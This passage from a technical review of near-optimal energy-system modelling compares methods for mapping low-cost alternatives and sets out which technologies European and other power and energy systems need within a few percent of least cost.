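The other methods do not normally build an outer region, so Turan and colleagues constructed one from each method's results. A large gap could therefore mean that a method had missed many designs, or only that its results could not rule out more. To separate the two, they used ORACLE's finished map as a substitute for the true space:

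| Method | Gap provable from its own results (GW) | Gap measured against ORACLE's map (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | about 4.5 | about 0.8 |
| Variable minimum and maximum, then random | about 4.5 | about 0.8 |
| Efficient random generation | about 4.5 | about 2 |

The random methods had found nearly all the near-optimal designs, but an analyst without ORACLE's map would not have known it. Hop-skip-jump's provable gap hardly moved in 200 runs, and its hull was very small compared with the others. SPORES improved quickly at first and then stalled.

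Turan and colleagues also looked for near-optimal designs as different as possible from any that another method had returned. Hop-skip-jump had found nothing close to a design with a lot of gas, wind and solar together, so a planner relying on its results would wrongly conclude that a system with a lot of wind cannot also have a lot of gas and solar. The minimum and maximum method had missed a design with moderate amounts of all three, but this is less serious because Turan and colleagues measured the distance to individual designs, not to mixtures of them. The hull of those designs comes within about 0.8 gigawatts of the whole space, so some mixture of them would be close to the missing design.

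An earlier comparison, *Measuring exploration* (Lau, Patankar and Jenkins, 2024), had similar results. It tested four existing methods, including on a three-zone model covering every hour of a year. Random vectors explored the space most broadly, the minimum and maximum method found the most extreme designs, and the two were equally fast. Lau and colleagues recommend combining the two and running them in parallel. They also advise weighting capacities rather than electricity generated, because a search that rewards generation directly can return a schedule that no cost-conscious operator would follow.

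The comparison used an estimate of the hull's volume because the exact volume is too hard to calculate in many dimensions. Turan and colleagues object that the estimate does not always rise when the true volume does. In their own benchmark, which did not use the estimate, random vectors and the minimum and maximum method still ranked as the best of the simple methods.

Funplex is designed to reduce the computation each run needs. The simplex algorithm solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the feasible region until no neighbouring corner is better. Ordinary searches restart this process for every direction and keep only the final corner. Funplex keeps every near-optimal corner it passes, checks whether each one is already the answer for any other direction, and starts the next search where the last one ended.

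Funke and colleagues tested Funplex on a small energy hub with 450 decision variables, using four key variables, 5% slack and 200 directions. Funplex took 19 seconds, compared with 125 for random directions and 155 for SPORES. They describe this as five times faster, though by these times Funplex was more than six times faster than either method. Random directions produced a hull with 80% of the volume of Funplex's, and SPORES produced one with 73%. Part of this advantage came from rescaling the variables. Without rescaling, a technology measured in large numbers, such as solar panels in square metres, dominates the search direction.

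These speeds come from the researchers' own simplex program, which took 7 seconds to solve the model once. The commercial solver Gurobi took 0.2 seconds, so 200 separate Gurobi runs would take about 40 seconds. Funplex also became unstable above 1,000 decision variables, while the European model in the G-ORACLE test has 2.7 million. The Funplex results show that ordinary searches repeat a lot of work, but Funplex is not yet practical for national planning.

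### Extreme designs and what lies between them

Searches that follow a direction tend to return extreme designs. A run that minimizes gas keeps replacing gas until it reaches a limit, usually the budget. In the example, both the all-solar and the wind-and-gas plans spend the full 2%. When Pedersen and colleagues ran the minimum and maximum method on their European model, all of its designs used the whole 10% slack. A reader who saw only these designs might conclude that any departure from the optimum costs 10% more, or that every alternative goes to an extreme in at least one technology.

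The moderate designs are in the interior of the space, which linear objectives do not normally reach. Lau and colleagues, in their work on continuous alternatives, point out that optimizing over mixtures of known designs returns one of those designs unless the user adds a new constraint. To reach the interior, an analyst can add such constraints, choose the mixture by hand or draw it at random. The capacities of a mixed design are exact, and so are quantities that depend only on capacity, such as land use. Its emissions are only an estimate, because a real operator might run the mixed fleet differently.

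Pedersen and colleagues drew 500,000 plans spread evenly through the hull. Their method divides the hull into simplexes, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three, and draws plans from each in proportion to its volume. To draw a plan from a triangle, a computer picks two random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.2 and 0.7, which divide the interval into lengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. These lengths become the weights on the three corners. For the region with gas, weighting the all-wind plan by 0.2, the wind-and-gas plan by 0.5 and the all-solar plan by 0.3 gives 45 TWh of wind, 30 of solar and 25 of gas, at 1.6% above the minimum cost. A computer can draw more than 100,000 plans a minute this way.

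Dividing the hull becomes impractical beyond about ten variables. Turan and colleagues suggest hit-and-run sampling instead, which repeatedly picks a random direction and moves to a random point within the space along that direction.

Lau and colleagues warn that how often a value appears among the alternatives has no relation to how likely it is in the real world, so the most common kinds of plan should not be read as the most likely. If every search direction in the example is equally likely, the all-solar plan comes up in 44.9% of runs, the all-wind plan in 37.5% and the wind-and-gas plan in 17.6%. These shares depend only on how sharp the triangle's corners are, because a sharper corner is the best point for a wider range of directions.

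Sampling evenly removes this distortion, and Pedersen and colleagues argue that the resulting density is informative. They say that a value shared by many plans is more robust because there are more ways to reach it, and that solutions in dense regions are more likely to be built. The first point has some merit, since a planner in a dense region has more room to change course. But it doesn't follow that solutions there are more likely to be built, because the density depends on which totals the analyst chose to track.

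In the example, an even sample of the triangle averages 33 TWh of solar. If the analyst counts rooftop solar and solar farms as separate variables, at the same price, an even sample of the new three-dimensional space averages 50 TWh, even though the region and its costs have not changed. The average rises because there are more ways to divide a large amount of solar between rooftops and farms than a small amount.

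Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that some totals can be reached through many more detailed designs than others, and that their even sample of the totals does not account for this. Measuring these differences would take far more computing.

### Models with yes-or-no decisions

Modelling All Alternatives and ORACLE both depend on convexity, so they do not work for models with yes-or-no decisions. The hull would contain plans with half a reactor, so its volume would overstate the range of plans that could be built. In their 2025 review, Lombardi and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest more research on heuristic search methods that do not need convexity.

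An analyst can still cap the cost and search in different directions, as Chang, Brill and Hopkins did with sewers. Each plan found this way is valid, but searching in directions based on the totals can miss plans inside the convex hull. For example, a plan with one reactor and a moderate amount of wind might never appear, because in every direction a plan with either no reactors or two scores better.

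Fixing all the yes-or-no decisions makes the mapping easier because it leaves a linear program, whose near-optimal space is convex. The full near-optimal space is the union of these convex spaces, one for each combination of decisions. With 20 yes-or-no decisions there are about a million combinations, although many of their spaces will be empty because no plan with those decisions meets demand within the budget.

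Viens and colleagues point to several tools from other fields for finding such plans. One is the no-good cut, a constraint that excludes a single combination of yes-or-no decisions and allows all the others. The analyst solves the model, adds a cut for the plan it returned, and solves again. If 1 means "build" and 0 means "don't build", and the last plan built A and B but not C, the cut is

(1 − A) + (1 − B) + C ≥ 1,

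so at least one of the three decisions must change. Another approach, the one-tree algorithm, continues the search that found the optimum instead of starting again for each alternative.

The commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX can also return a "solution pool" of several good plans. Viens and colleagues caution that the companies don't publish how these features work, and that it is unclear how the solvers treat plans that make the same yes-or-no decisions but differ in continuous quantities, such as the size of a wind farm. If every decision in a model is discrete, an exhaustive search can show whether any plan besides the optimum is within the slack.

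## How different can power systems be within a few percent of least cost?

Power systems that cost at most 2% more than the minimum can have very different amounts of wind and solar capacity. Lombardi and colleagues combined six studies of individual European countries, the western United States and Europe as a whole. One of the six produced 441 designs for Europe's entire energy system. Within the 2% limit, wind capacity differed from that of the least-cost design by as much as 47%, and solar capacity by as much as 68%.

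These percentages are shares of all the renewable capacity in the optimum, not of its wind or solar capacity alone:

deviation = |near-optimal capacity − cost-optimal capacity| ÷ total renewable capacity in the optimum.

Suppose the cheapest design has 600 gigawatts (GW) of wind and 400 GW of solar, for a total of 1,000 GW. A 47% deviation in wind is then 470 GW, so a near-optimal design could have as little as 130 GW of wind or as much as 1,070 GW. A 68% deviation in solar is 680 GW, which must be an increase because the cheapest design has only 400 GW of solar. Dividing by the total makes systems of different sizes comparable, and it works even if the cheapest design has no solar.

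The two figures are the largest deviations in any of the six studies, which means many systems will offer less choice. The solar figure is larger partly because a gigawatt of panels generates less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of turbines. Replacing wind with solar therefore adds more gigawatts than it removes, and Neumann and Brown say this explains much of the variety in total capacity in their own results.

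### A fully renewable Europe

Neumann and Brown's European model shows how the ranges widen as the slack increases. The model kept today's hydropower and transmission grid, could reinforce the grid, and built everything else from scratch. Neumann and Brown solved it for emission cuts of 80%, 95% and 100% from 1990 levels. For each target they tried eight levels of slack, from 0.5% to 10%. At each level they minimized and then maximized each of eight totals: all wind, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar, gas turbines, hydrogen storage, batteries and transmission. This gave 384 near-optimal designs.

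The cheapest system with no emissions cost 246 billion euros a year. Offshore wind supplied about 55% of the electricity, onshore wind 24%, solar 16% and river hydropower 5%. The transmission network was 71% larger than today's.

At 0.5% slack, onshore wind capacity could already rise or fall by about 200 GW, and offshore wind by about 150 GW. Very little of the increase can be idle turbines. In the fully renewable system, 0.5% is about 1.2 billion euros a year. At the study's prices, a kilowatt of onshore wind costs about 118 euros a year, so the extra money would buy only about 10 GW. Savings from replacing other equipment must cover the cost of the other 190 GW.

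Larger departures from the optimum needed more slack:

| Change to the fully renewable system | Slack | Extra cost allowed (billion euros a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One third less solar | 1% | 2.5 |
| No onshore wind | 4% | 9.8 |
| No offshore wind | 7.5% | 18.5 |
| No solar | 10% | 24.6 |

The exact thresholds could be somewhat lower, because Neumann and Brown tested only eight levels. Onshore wind, for example, might become unnecessary anywhere between 3% and 4% above least cost. The figures also depend on a single set of cost assumptions.

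Every design within 10% of the minimum cost needed wind power, whether onshore, offshore or both. Fully renewable designs in this range needed more than 500 GW of wind in total, about two-thirds of the capacity in the optimum. They also needed some hydrogen storage and some grid reinforcement, but not batteries. The size of the network could range from slightly larger than today's to almost twice as large.

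Neumann and Brown then looked at countries one at a time, in another 1,584 designs that cut emissions by 95%. Any one country could give up any one generation or storage technology, with its neighbours making up the difference, while the total cost stayed within 5% of the minimum.

A newer European model gives similarly wide ranges. Hajikazemi and Steinke, whose model has one location for each of 34 countries and allows gas turbines, found these limits at 5% slack:

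| Technology | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Offshore wind, fixed to the seabed | 49 GW | 159 GW |
| Offshore wind, floating | 0 GW | 78 GW |
| Solar panels, fixed | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 0 GW | 964 GW |
| Gas turbines | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Batteries | 0 GWh | 2,336 GWh |

These numbers depend partly on how finely the analyst divides the technologies. Fixed and sun-tracking solar panels are nearly interchangeable, so a design can swap one for the other at little cost. Each therefore has a wide range, but part of that range reflects a choice between two kinds of solar power rather than between solar power and something else.

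### Beyond the power sector

In 2024, Aditya Sinha and colleagues studied the whole US energy system, including transport and industry. According to NC State's *Study Outlines Cost-Effective Paths to Eliminating Greenhouse Gas Production*, they ran the Temoa model 1,100 times, each time favouring or penalizing different technologies. Every plan had to eliminate net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and cost at most 1% more than the cheapest way of doing so.

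Some results hardly varied across the 1,100 plans. Solar, wind and grid storage expanded in all of them, transport used much less oil, and coal power without carbon capture disappeared. Use of other technologies, including hydrogen and direct air capture (which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere), ranged from none to widespread. Most plans had no synthetic fuels made from carbon dioxide and no coal plants with carbon capture, but plans that included either one used a lot of it.

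Sinha describes two plans that represent larger groups of similar results. Compared with the least-cost plan, one has lower emissions from electricity generation and more direct air capture. The other uses more electricity and captures and stores more carbon.

The 1,100 runs show that these very different plans are affordable. They are weaker evidence of what all affordable plans have in common, because a run designed to minimize wind power, for example, might produce a plan with less wind than any of the 1,100.

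Price and Keppo, in *Modelling to generate alternatives* (2017), applied the approach to the whole world. Their model divides the world into 16 regions and plans their energy supply to 2050. To measure how much two plans differ, they added up the differences in cumulative use of ten energy sources, such as coal, oil and wind:

D = |coal₁ − coal₂| + |oil₁ − oil₂| + … + |wind₁ − wind₂|.

The first run looked for the plan within the cost limit that differed most from the least-cost plan. Each later run maximized the distance to the closest earlier plan, so that it could not repeat one. The runs produced five alternatives at each of three cost limits, set 1%, 5% and 10% above the minimum.

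Without any climate policy, letting total cost rise 1% above the minimum allowed coal use to vary by about 50% in either direction and gas use by about 30%. Annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 could be 10 billion tonnes higher or lower than in the cheapest plan.

Oil use varied by only about 10% at 1% slack, and oil use in transport varied by at most about 20% even at 10% slack. Price and Keppo caution that spending 10% more might still transform transport. Their search rewarded any change in the mix of energy sources, and replacing oil in transport was an expensive way to produce one. A search aimed directly at transport might have found much more variety.

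Five alternatives are also too few to show the full range. In almost every year, emissions varied more among the plans at 5% slack than among those at 10%. Any plan allowed at 5% is also allowed at 10%, so the search at 10% must have missed some of the variety. Hop-skip-jump missed even more when Price and Keppo tried it on the same model, since its later alternatives hardly differed from its first.

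### Why the first percent matters most

The range of possible capacities for any one technology usually widens fastest close to the least-cost design. In Neumann and Brown's model, letting the total cost rise 1% above the minimum made a third of the solar capacity unnecessary, but some solar was still needed at 7.5%.

In a linear program, the widening can never speed up as the slack increases. Let M(ε) be the largest solar capacity possible at slack ε. Take a design that reaches the maximum at slack ε₁ and another that reaches it at ε₂, and mix them half and half. The mixture costs no more than the average of the two budgets, and its solar capacity is the average of the two maximums. The maximum at the average slack is therefore at least as large:

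M((ε₁ + ε₂)/2) ≥ (M(ε₁) + M(ε₂))/2.

This makes M concave, so each extra percentage point of slack raises the maximum by no more than the one before. By the same argument, each extra point lowers the minimum by no more than the one before, so the width of the range is also concave. Compared with the range at 10% slack, the range is therefore at least half as wide at 5% and at least a tenth as wide at 1%.

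The proof still allows the range to widen at a constant rate. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, explain why the widening usually slows. The first changes swap technologies that cost almost the same, such as electric and gas boilers in hours when electricity is cheap. After those swaps, further changes need more expensive substitutes or are restricted by limits on how much of a technology can be installed.

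They measured the effect for an industrial site in Germany that needs steam, heating, cooling and electricity from 2025 to 2045. They considered seven scenarios for future energy and carbon prices. A plan's regret in a scenario is the percentage by which it costs more than the best plan for that scenario. They limited each plan's highest regret across the seven scenarios, rather than its cost above a single optimum. No plan had a highest regret below 2.2%.

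On average, the capacity ranges were about 30% as wide with a limit of 2.5% as with a limit of 10%, and about 60% as wide with a limit of 3.5%. Raising the limit from 2.5% to 3.5% therefore widened the ranges almost as much as raising it from 3.5% to 10%. These results come from one factory site, which may not be typical of national systems, but theory predicts this pattern for any linear model.

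Part of the ranges' width came from surplus capacity, which a plan adds without removing anything else and then hardly uses. A run that maximizes a technology keeps adding it until the budget runs out, needed or not. Nearly all the on-site hydrogen production capacity was surplus, while none of the on-site wind and solar capacity was. But surplus capacity does not explain why the ranges widen so quickly at first. When Schricker and colleagues counted only searches that minimized capacity, the ranges at 2.5% were still 29% as wide as at 10%.

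The upper ends of the ranges are more suspect when the slack is large. In the fully renewable European system, 10% slack is 24.6 billion euros a year. At Neumann and Brown's prices, that would pay for about 390 GW of solar panels that never generated anything. Some surplus capacity could still be useful, for example as a reserve against outages or extreme weather that the model leaves out.

### Do stricter emission limits reduce the choice?

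Price and Keppo found less variety when they required global carbon dioxide emissions to fall to half their 2005 level by 2050. In plans within 1% of the lowest cost, coal use could range from about 25% below to about 50% above its level in the cheapest plan. Most other energy sources also varied less than they did without climate policy. Neumann and Brown reported the opposite for European electricity, where the ranges of capacity widened as the emission target became stricter.

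The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Price and Keppo tracked percentage changes in the use of each energy source. Most of the variety they found came from coal and gas, which an emission limit restricts. Neumann and Brown tracked gigawatts, and a system without fossil fuels needs more wind and solar capacity, which leaves more capacity to rearrange.

The definition of slack also matters. Any design that eliminates emissions also meets the 80% target, so for the same total budget, the stricter target cannot offer more choice. But the budget does not stay the same, because slack is a percentage of the minimum cost:

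| Emission cut | Minimum cost (billion euros a year) | Budget at 10% slack (billion euros a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 165 | 182 |
| 95% | 207 | 228 |
| 100% | 246 | 271 |

Even the cheapest system without emissions costs more than the whole budget for the 80% target. The ranges are wider under the stricter target, but a planner can use them only by accepting a bill about 50% higher.

Neumann and Brown also found that stricter emission targets make more investments necessary. With an 80% emissions cut, the system could avoid all grid reinforcement at 2% slack, but with a 100% cut it needed some reinforcement even at 10% slack. The two studies agree that emission limits rule out options. Price and Keppo add that they might have found more options under their limit if they had searched for differences within each sector rather than in total energy use.

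### Why the ranges overstate the choice

Adding up the ranges of single technologies can be misleading, as Neumann and Brown's results at 0.5% slack show. Onshore wind capacity could vary by about 200 GW and offshore by about 150 GW, which would add up to 350 GW if the two were independent. But total wind capacity could vary by only about 100 GW, so most of the freedom was in replacing one kind of wind with the other.

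Schricker and colleagues measured how much choice remains after a planner fixes one decision, such as the battery capacity in 2035. They tested 58 capacities, each for one group of technologies in one year. With the regret limit at 2.5%, fixing one capacity typically left the others with an average of 73% of their ranges. With the limit at 10%, it left them with 96%. The choice narrowed least when the capacity was fixed close to its value in the plan with the lowest worst-case regret, and most when it was fixed close to the end of its range.

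Spending on surplus equipment restricted the remaining choices more than other decisions did. At the 2.5% limit, fixing one capacity at a level that included surplus typically left the other capacities with 58% of their ranges, compared with 87% for other decisions. These figures cover only the first decision, and each later one can narrow the remaining ranges further.

Planners may have much less freedom in dividing emission cuts among countries. In *Using Modeling All Alternatives to explore 55% decarbonization scenarios*, Pedersen, Andersen and colleagues (2023) studied ways of sharing cuts of 55% to 75% across Europe's electricity sector, starting from existing power stations. Only very particular ways of sharing them reached the minimum cost, and most cost at least 5% more.

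This is compatible with Neumann and Brown's finding that any one country could give up any one technology within 5% of least cost. Their runs restricted a single country and let all the others adjust. An effort-sharing agreement sets a target for every country at once, so no neighbour is free to make up the difference.

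## Which technologies does every near-optimal design need, and which can it do without?

The runs that minimize and maximize a technology under the cost cap also show which technologies are must-haves and which are must-avoids. If the minimum is above zero, the technology is a must-have at that slack, because every near-optimal design includes at least that much of it. If the minimum is zero, at least one near-optimal design does without it. If the maximum is zero, the technology is a must-avoid. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) calls a technology a real choice if it appears in some designs but not others.

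### Why must-avoids are rare

Almost nothing is a must-avoid in a linear model, because the slack can cover the cost of capacity that never runs. In the region from the earlier examples, 1% slack is 50 million euros a year, enough for 200 megawatts of a technology that costs 250 euros per kilowatt each year. A technology's maximum capacity can be zero only if a constraint other than cost rules it out, such as an emission limit, or if it must be built in units too large for the slack to cover. A planner who wants to identify unattractive technologies therefore has to look for small maximums.

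Bergup and colleagues found no must-avoid technologies in 691 designs for the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum, a German campus that uses about 210 gigawatt-hours a year. The only must-have was electricity bought from the grid, which they call trivial because the campus had no alternative. But they pooled designs with slacks of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, so a must-have had to be in every design even at 30% slack, and other technologies might be indispensable at 1%.

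### Requirements on groups of technologies

Testing technologies one at a time can miss the most important requirements. In the region with wind, solar and gas, none of the three is a must-have at 2% slack. But minimizing the combined output of wind and solar gives 50 TWh, so every near-optimal plan gets at least half its electricity from the two together.

In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the amounts of two technologies, the minimum of their sum is at least as large as the sum of their minimums:

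min (z₁ + z₂) ≥ min z₁ + min z₂.

The right side can be zero while the left side is large, because the design that minimizes one technology usually replaces it with the other. This difference tends to be larger when the two technologies are better substitutes.

Dubois and Ernst (2021) make such group requirements the main result of *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*. They define a necessary condition as a statement true of every design within the slack. There are infinitely many, since a system that needs at least 600 GW of wind and solar also needs at least 599 GW, 598 GW and so on. Decision-makers only have to know the strongest one, which implies all the others.

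A single run of the model finds the strongest lower bound on the sum of a group of investments that holds for every near-optimal design. Let x list a design's investments, let d be a list of zeros and ones that picks out those in the group, and let c* be the minimum of d·x over the near-optimal space. Every near-optimal design then satisfies d·x ≥ c*. No higher bound holds, because the design that reaches the minimum would violate it. The proof doesn't use convexity, so it also covers models with yes-or-no decisions, provided the solver finds the true minimum.

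Dubois and Ernst applied this to a model of the European grid in 2050 that had to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 99% from 1990 levels. They measured transmission in terawatt-kilometres (TWkm), where 1 TWkm is a gigawatt of capacity over 1,000 kilometres.

| New investment | Cheapest design | Least possible at higher slack |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar together | 862 GW | at least 600 GW, even at 20% |
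| Onshore wind | 168 GW | falls to 0 by 20% |
| Large solar farms | 367 GW | falls to 0 by 20% |
| Batteries | 249 GW | 0 at 5% |
| All transmission lines | 146 TWkm | about half at 10%, then levels off near 60 TWkm |

With more than 2.5% cost slack, the system could leave any single connection between countries unexpanded, though it still needed a much larger network overall. A government that opposed one line could therefore find a plan without it that stayed within the cost limit, but no such plan would be left if every government did the same.

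In Dubois and Ernst's model, offshore wind was the only one of the three renewable technologies that the system still needed at 20% slack. Neumann and Brown's fully renewable system could do without it at 7.5%. The two models differ in many ways, but Dubois and Ernst's 447 GW cap on onshore wind may partly explain the difference, because it limits how much offshore wind can be replaced by onshore. They also warn that a condition that is necessary under one set of input assumptions may not be necessary under another.

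### A carbon-neutral Europe with few must-haves

*Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality* (Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2022) examines which technologies every near-optimal design of the whole European energy system needs. Its model covers 35 countries, divided into 98 regions, over a year in two-hour steps. Each design must meet all demand for electricity, heat, transport and industry, including fuel for ships and aircraft, without fossil fuels or energy imports. Synthetic fuels, hydrocarbons made from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, can replace oil and gas. The search produced 441 designs within 10% of the lowest cost.

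Pickering and colleagues compared the designs on nine measures taken from policy debates:

| Measure | Range across the 441 designs |
|---|---|
| Share of the available biofuel used | 0–100% |
| Share of heat from electricity | 4–100% |
| Share of road transport that is electric | 53–100% |
| Wind and solar output wasted | 0–6% |
| Rate at which all storage can discharge | 0.03–11 terawatts |
| Average electricity imports per country | 4–69 TWh a year |
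| Match between car charging and electricity supply (1 = perfect) | 0.52–0.92 |
| Concentration of electricity production (0 = even, 1 = all in one region) | 0.54–0.74 |
| Concentration of synthetic fuel production relative to local demand (same scale) | 0.64–0.99 |

The researchers conclude that there are "few must haves" among the technologies. Some designs used all the available biofuel, which here means residues from farming and forestry, while others used almost none. Electric heating could be nearly universal or nearly absent. The designs also did not strictly need "firm" power stations running on biofuels, nuclear energy or fossil fuels with carbon capture, which many other studies had treated as necessary.

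Road transport was the main exception, because at least 53% of it was electric in every design. Electric vehicles need much less energy than vehicles that burn synthetic fuel, which takes a lot of extra electricity to make. All the designs also required a huge expansion of wind and solar power. If it followed a typical S-shaped curve to 2050, their combined output would have to rise by 681 to 932 TWh in the fastest year. The most Europe had ever added in a year was 66 TWh.

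### How one preference limits the others

An optional technology can become necessary once a planner makes another choice. To see how, Pickering and colleagues scaled each of nine measures so that its highest value was 100%. They then kept only the designs within 15 percentage points of the lowest value on one measure and looked at how much the other eight could still vary.

Low biofuel use was one of the most restrictive choices, and the designs that remained relied heavily on electric heating and on charging cars when electricity was plentiful. Buildings in the model can get heat from electricity, biofuel, waste or synthetic fuel. Waste is limited and synthetic fuel takes a lot of electricity to make, so without biofuel, heating directly with electricity is cheaper. Controlled charging then helps match the larger demand for electricity to a supply that varies with the weather.

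Other preferences had different effects:

- Low storage still left a choice about biofuel use, grid expansion and electric heating.
- Spreading electricity and fuel production more evenly across Europe required almost all road vehicles to be electric.
- Low electricity trade between countries practically fixed all the other measures.

No design came close to the lowest value on more than four of the nine measures at once.

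Combinations of preferences also affected where to build. Designs with little storage, biofuel or wasted electricity tended to make much of Europe's synthetic fuel in Britain and Ireland, where the wind is strong. Pickering and colleagues also describe a design that moved fuel production to eastern Europe, but it used all the available biofuel and needed much more transmission across the continent. Another design used more solar power in southern Europe and far less wind overall. It needed only moderate electric heating and limited grid expansion.

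These restrictions may be somewhat exaggerated, because Pickering and colleagues filtered existing designs instead of searching again. Only some of the 441 designs used little biofuel, and a new search with a cap on biofuel could find others with less electric heating. For follow-up work, they recommend that planners first narrow the options to those that interest them and then generate new designs within those limits.

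Preferences had a similar effect on designs for the Bochum campus. Bergup and colleagues asked 11 stakeholders what they valued and took each person's top tenth of the designs. All of these designs used a deep geothermal plant and heat from a data centre at full capacity, although neither was a must-have in the full set.

### Biomass

In *Diversity of biomass usage pathways to achieve emissions targets*, Millinger, Hedenus and colleagues (2025) measured how much it would cost Europe to stop using biomass for energy. In their main scenario, emissions had to fall by 110% from 1990 levels, so Europe would remove more carbon dioxide than it emitted. Excluding all biomass except household waste raised the system cost by 20%, or 169 billion euros a year. That is about as much as excluding wind power would add, and twice as much as excluding solar power. With a net-zero target, excluding biomass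 raised the system cost by 14%.

Biomass was expensive to replace mainly because it supplies carbon. Aviation fuel and plastics need carbon, and a net-negative target requires storing some underground. Without biomass, machines must capture carbon dioxide from the air, which takes a lot of energy. When Millinger and colleagues removed the option of capturing carbon from biomass, giving up the biomass itself added only 6% to the cost.

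No single use of biomass was nearly as important as the total. At 0.5% slack, solid biomass could supply anything from none to all of the industrial heat it was suited to. At 3% slack, designs could do without making liquid fuels directly from biomass. The most expensive use to replace was burning methane from biomass in power stations when wind and solar output was low, which supplied only about 1% of electricity.

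At 10% slack, whether biomass was a must-have depended on how much of it the model could buy:

| Biomass available | Lowest cost with biomass (billion euros a year) | Lowest cost without it (billion euros a year) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium estimate of European residues | 906 | 991 | 9% |
| Medium estimate plus imports | 822 | 991 | 20% |
| High estimate of European residues | 788 | 991 | 26% |
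| High estimate plus imports | 768 | 991 | 29% |

The system without biomass costs the same in every row. A larger supply of biomass lowers the minimum cost and therefore the budget, until the system without biomass exceeds it. At 10% slack, this makes biomass a must-have in every row except the first, where it is scarcest. The system can physically work without biomass in those other rows, but it would cost over 10% more than the cheapest plan.

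This also helps explain why Pickering and colleagues found designs within 10% that used almost no biofuel. They allowed no imports, so their assumptions were closest to the first row, though their emissions target was less strict.

The 20% figure depends on other assumptions. It ranged from 13% to 25% as the assumed cost of equipment for capturing carbon from the air went from optimistic to pessimistic. It fell to 11% when imported biomass caused moderate emissions before reaching Europe. Allowing more underground storage also made biomass easier to give up, since Europe could then use more fossil fuel and store the carbon. But wind and solar together were indispensable even at 25% slack.

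### Carbon capture and removal

In *Near-optimal solutions for carbon capture, conversion, storage, and removal strategies*, Kalweit, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) expanded the options for removing carbon dioxide in a European model with a net-zero target. Besides capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the options included planting forests, spreading crushed rock that absorbs it, replacing annual crops with perennial ones, and making biochar, a stable charcoal that keeps carbon in the soil. The researchers searched at slacks of 1%, 3% and 5%, and included a run that minimized each relevant technology.

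Every near-optimal design needed underground carbon dioxide storage. The cheapest design stored 200 million tonnes a year, the most the model allowed. The minimum was 163 million tonnes at 1% slack and 96 million at 5%. Reducing storage meant using less fossil oil and more synthetic oil.

Every near-optimal design also needed some carbon capture at factories and power stations. The cheapest design captured 350 million tonnes at these sites, and the minimum was 188 million at 1% slack and 126 million at 5%. No single type of plant had to have capture equipment, as long as enough others did. Total capture, including capture from the air, could fall only from 412 million tonnes in the cheapest design to 384 million at 5% slack, so almost all the freedom was in where to capture the carbon.

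These requirements arise partly because Kalweit and colleagues fixed the emissions from industrial processes, the use of biomass for industrial heat and the demand for methanol in shipping before running the model. Designs might need less carbon capture if the model could change these quantities.

The other removal methods were easier to replace. At 1% slack, designs could leave out perennial crops and cut removal by crushed rock from 42 million tonnes to 2 million. Biochar, which the cheapest design did not use, could reach 80% of its potential. At 5% slack, synthetic oil could supply from 9% to 76% of oil demand, so Europe could either replace fossil oil or offset its emissions at a similar cost.

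Kalweit and colleagues list forests among the things that a 5% slack cannot completely replace. This is strictly correct, because forests removed at least 1 million tonnes a year in every near-optimal design. But they removed 83 million tonnes in the cheapest design. Near-optimal designs can do without almost 99% of that, so the size of the minimum is more informative than whether it is zero.

How far a technology can be reduced also depends on which substitutes are available. Kalweit and colleagues included more carbon removal methods and could reduce carbon capture from bioenergy to 38 million tonnes at 5% slack. They compare this with more than 250 million tonnes in the study by Millinger and colleagues, where capture from the air was the only substitute. Kalweit and colleagues also assumed much less biomass and underground storage, so the additional removal methods explain only part of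 the difference.

### Imported hydrogen and synthetic fuels

In *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025) studied how Belgium could import 20 TWh of hydrogen a year from Morocco, either as hydrogen or as ammonia, methane or methanol that plants in Belgium would convert back to hydrogen. For each option, they mapped the designs within 10% of the lowest cost.

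For hydrogen, ammonia and methane, the only technology that every near-optimal design needed was the electrolyser, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The model has no other way to make hydrogen, so this result is as trivial as the campus's need for grid electricity. More usefully, electrolyser capacity could fall to about 60% of its level in the cheapest design. Designs for methanol also needed at least about 12 gigawatts of solar panels and 16 gigawatt-hours of hydrogen storage, because the methanol plant has to run continuously.

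Every design for the Moroccan site that Kchaou and colleagues studied needs at least one of solar and wind, because the site has no grid connection. They conclude that solar, wind and storage are not strictly required, but for solar and wind this is true only of each separately. Hydrogen designs with little wind needed more solar panels, larger electrolysers and more hydrogen storage.

The 10% slack was applied to each option separately, which makes the choice between them look freer than it is. Hydrogen delivered by pipeline cost 91 euros per megawatt-hour, while the cheapest alternative, ammonia delivered by ship, cost 180. If Belgium applied a single 10% slack to the cheapest option overall, it could spend about 100 euros per megawatt-hour, which would allow only about a tenth of the hydrogen to arrive as ammonia.

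### False must-haves

If even one near-optimal design omits a technology, the modelled system can do without it. A technology that appears in hundreds of designs may still be unnecessary, because the search may have missed a design that omits it. An incomplete search can therefore overstate what a system needs, but not understate it.

If a search of the region with wind, solar and gas found only the all-wind and all-solar plans, the region would seem to need 100 TWh of wind and solar combined, when the true minimum at 2% slack is 50 TWh. The benchmarks by Turan and colleagues showed that such mistakes are a real risk in larger models.

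The 441 European designs are therefore better evidence of which technologies Europe can do without than of which it needs. Pickering and colleagues ran 14 searches that treated all technologies equally, 119 that looked for different locations for particular groups of technologies, and 308 that minimized particular technologies. The last group included transport technologies, so 53% may be close to the true minimum for electric road transport. But those searches also rewarded new locations for power generation, and a search with two aims may not reach the minimum for either. A search that minimized only the electric share of road transport, under the same 10% cap, would find the true minimum for this model.

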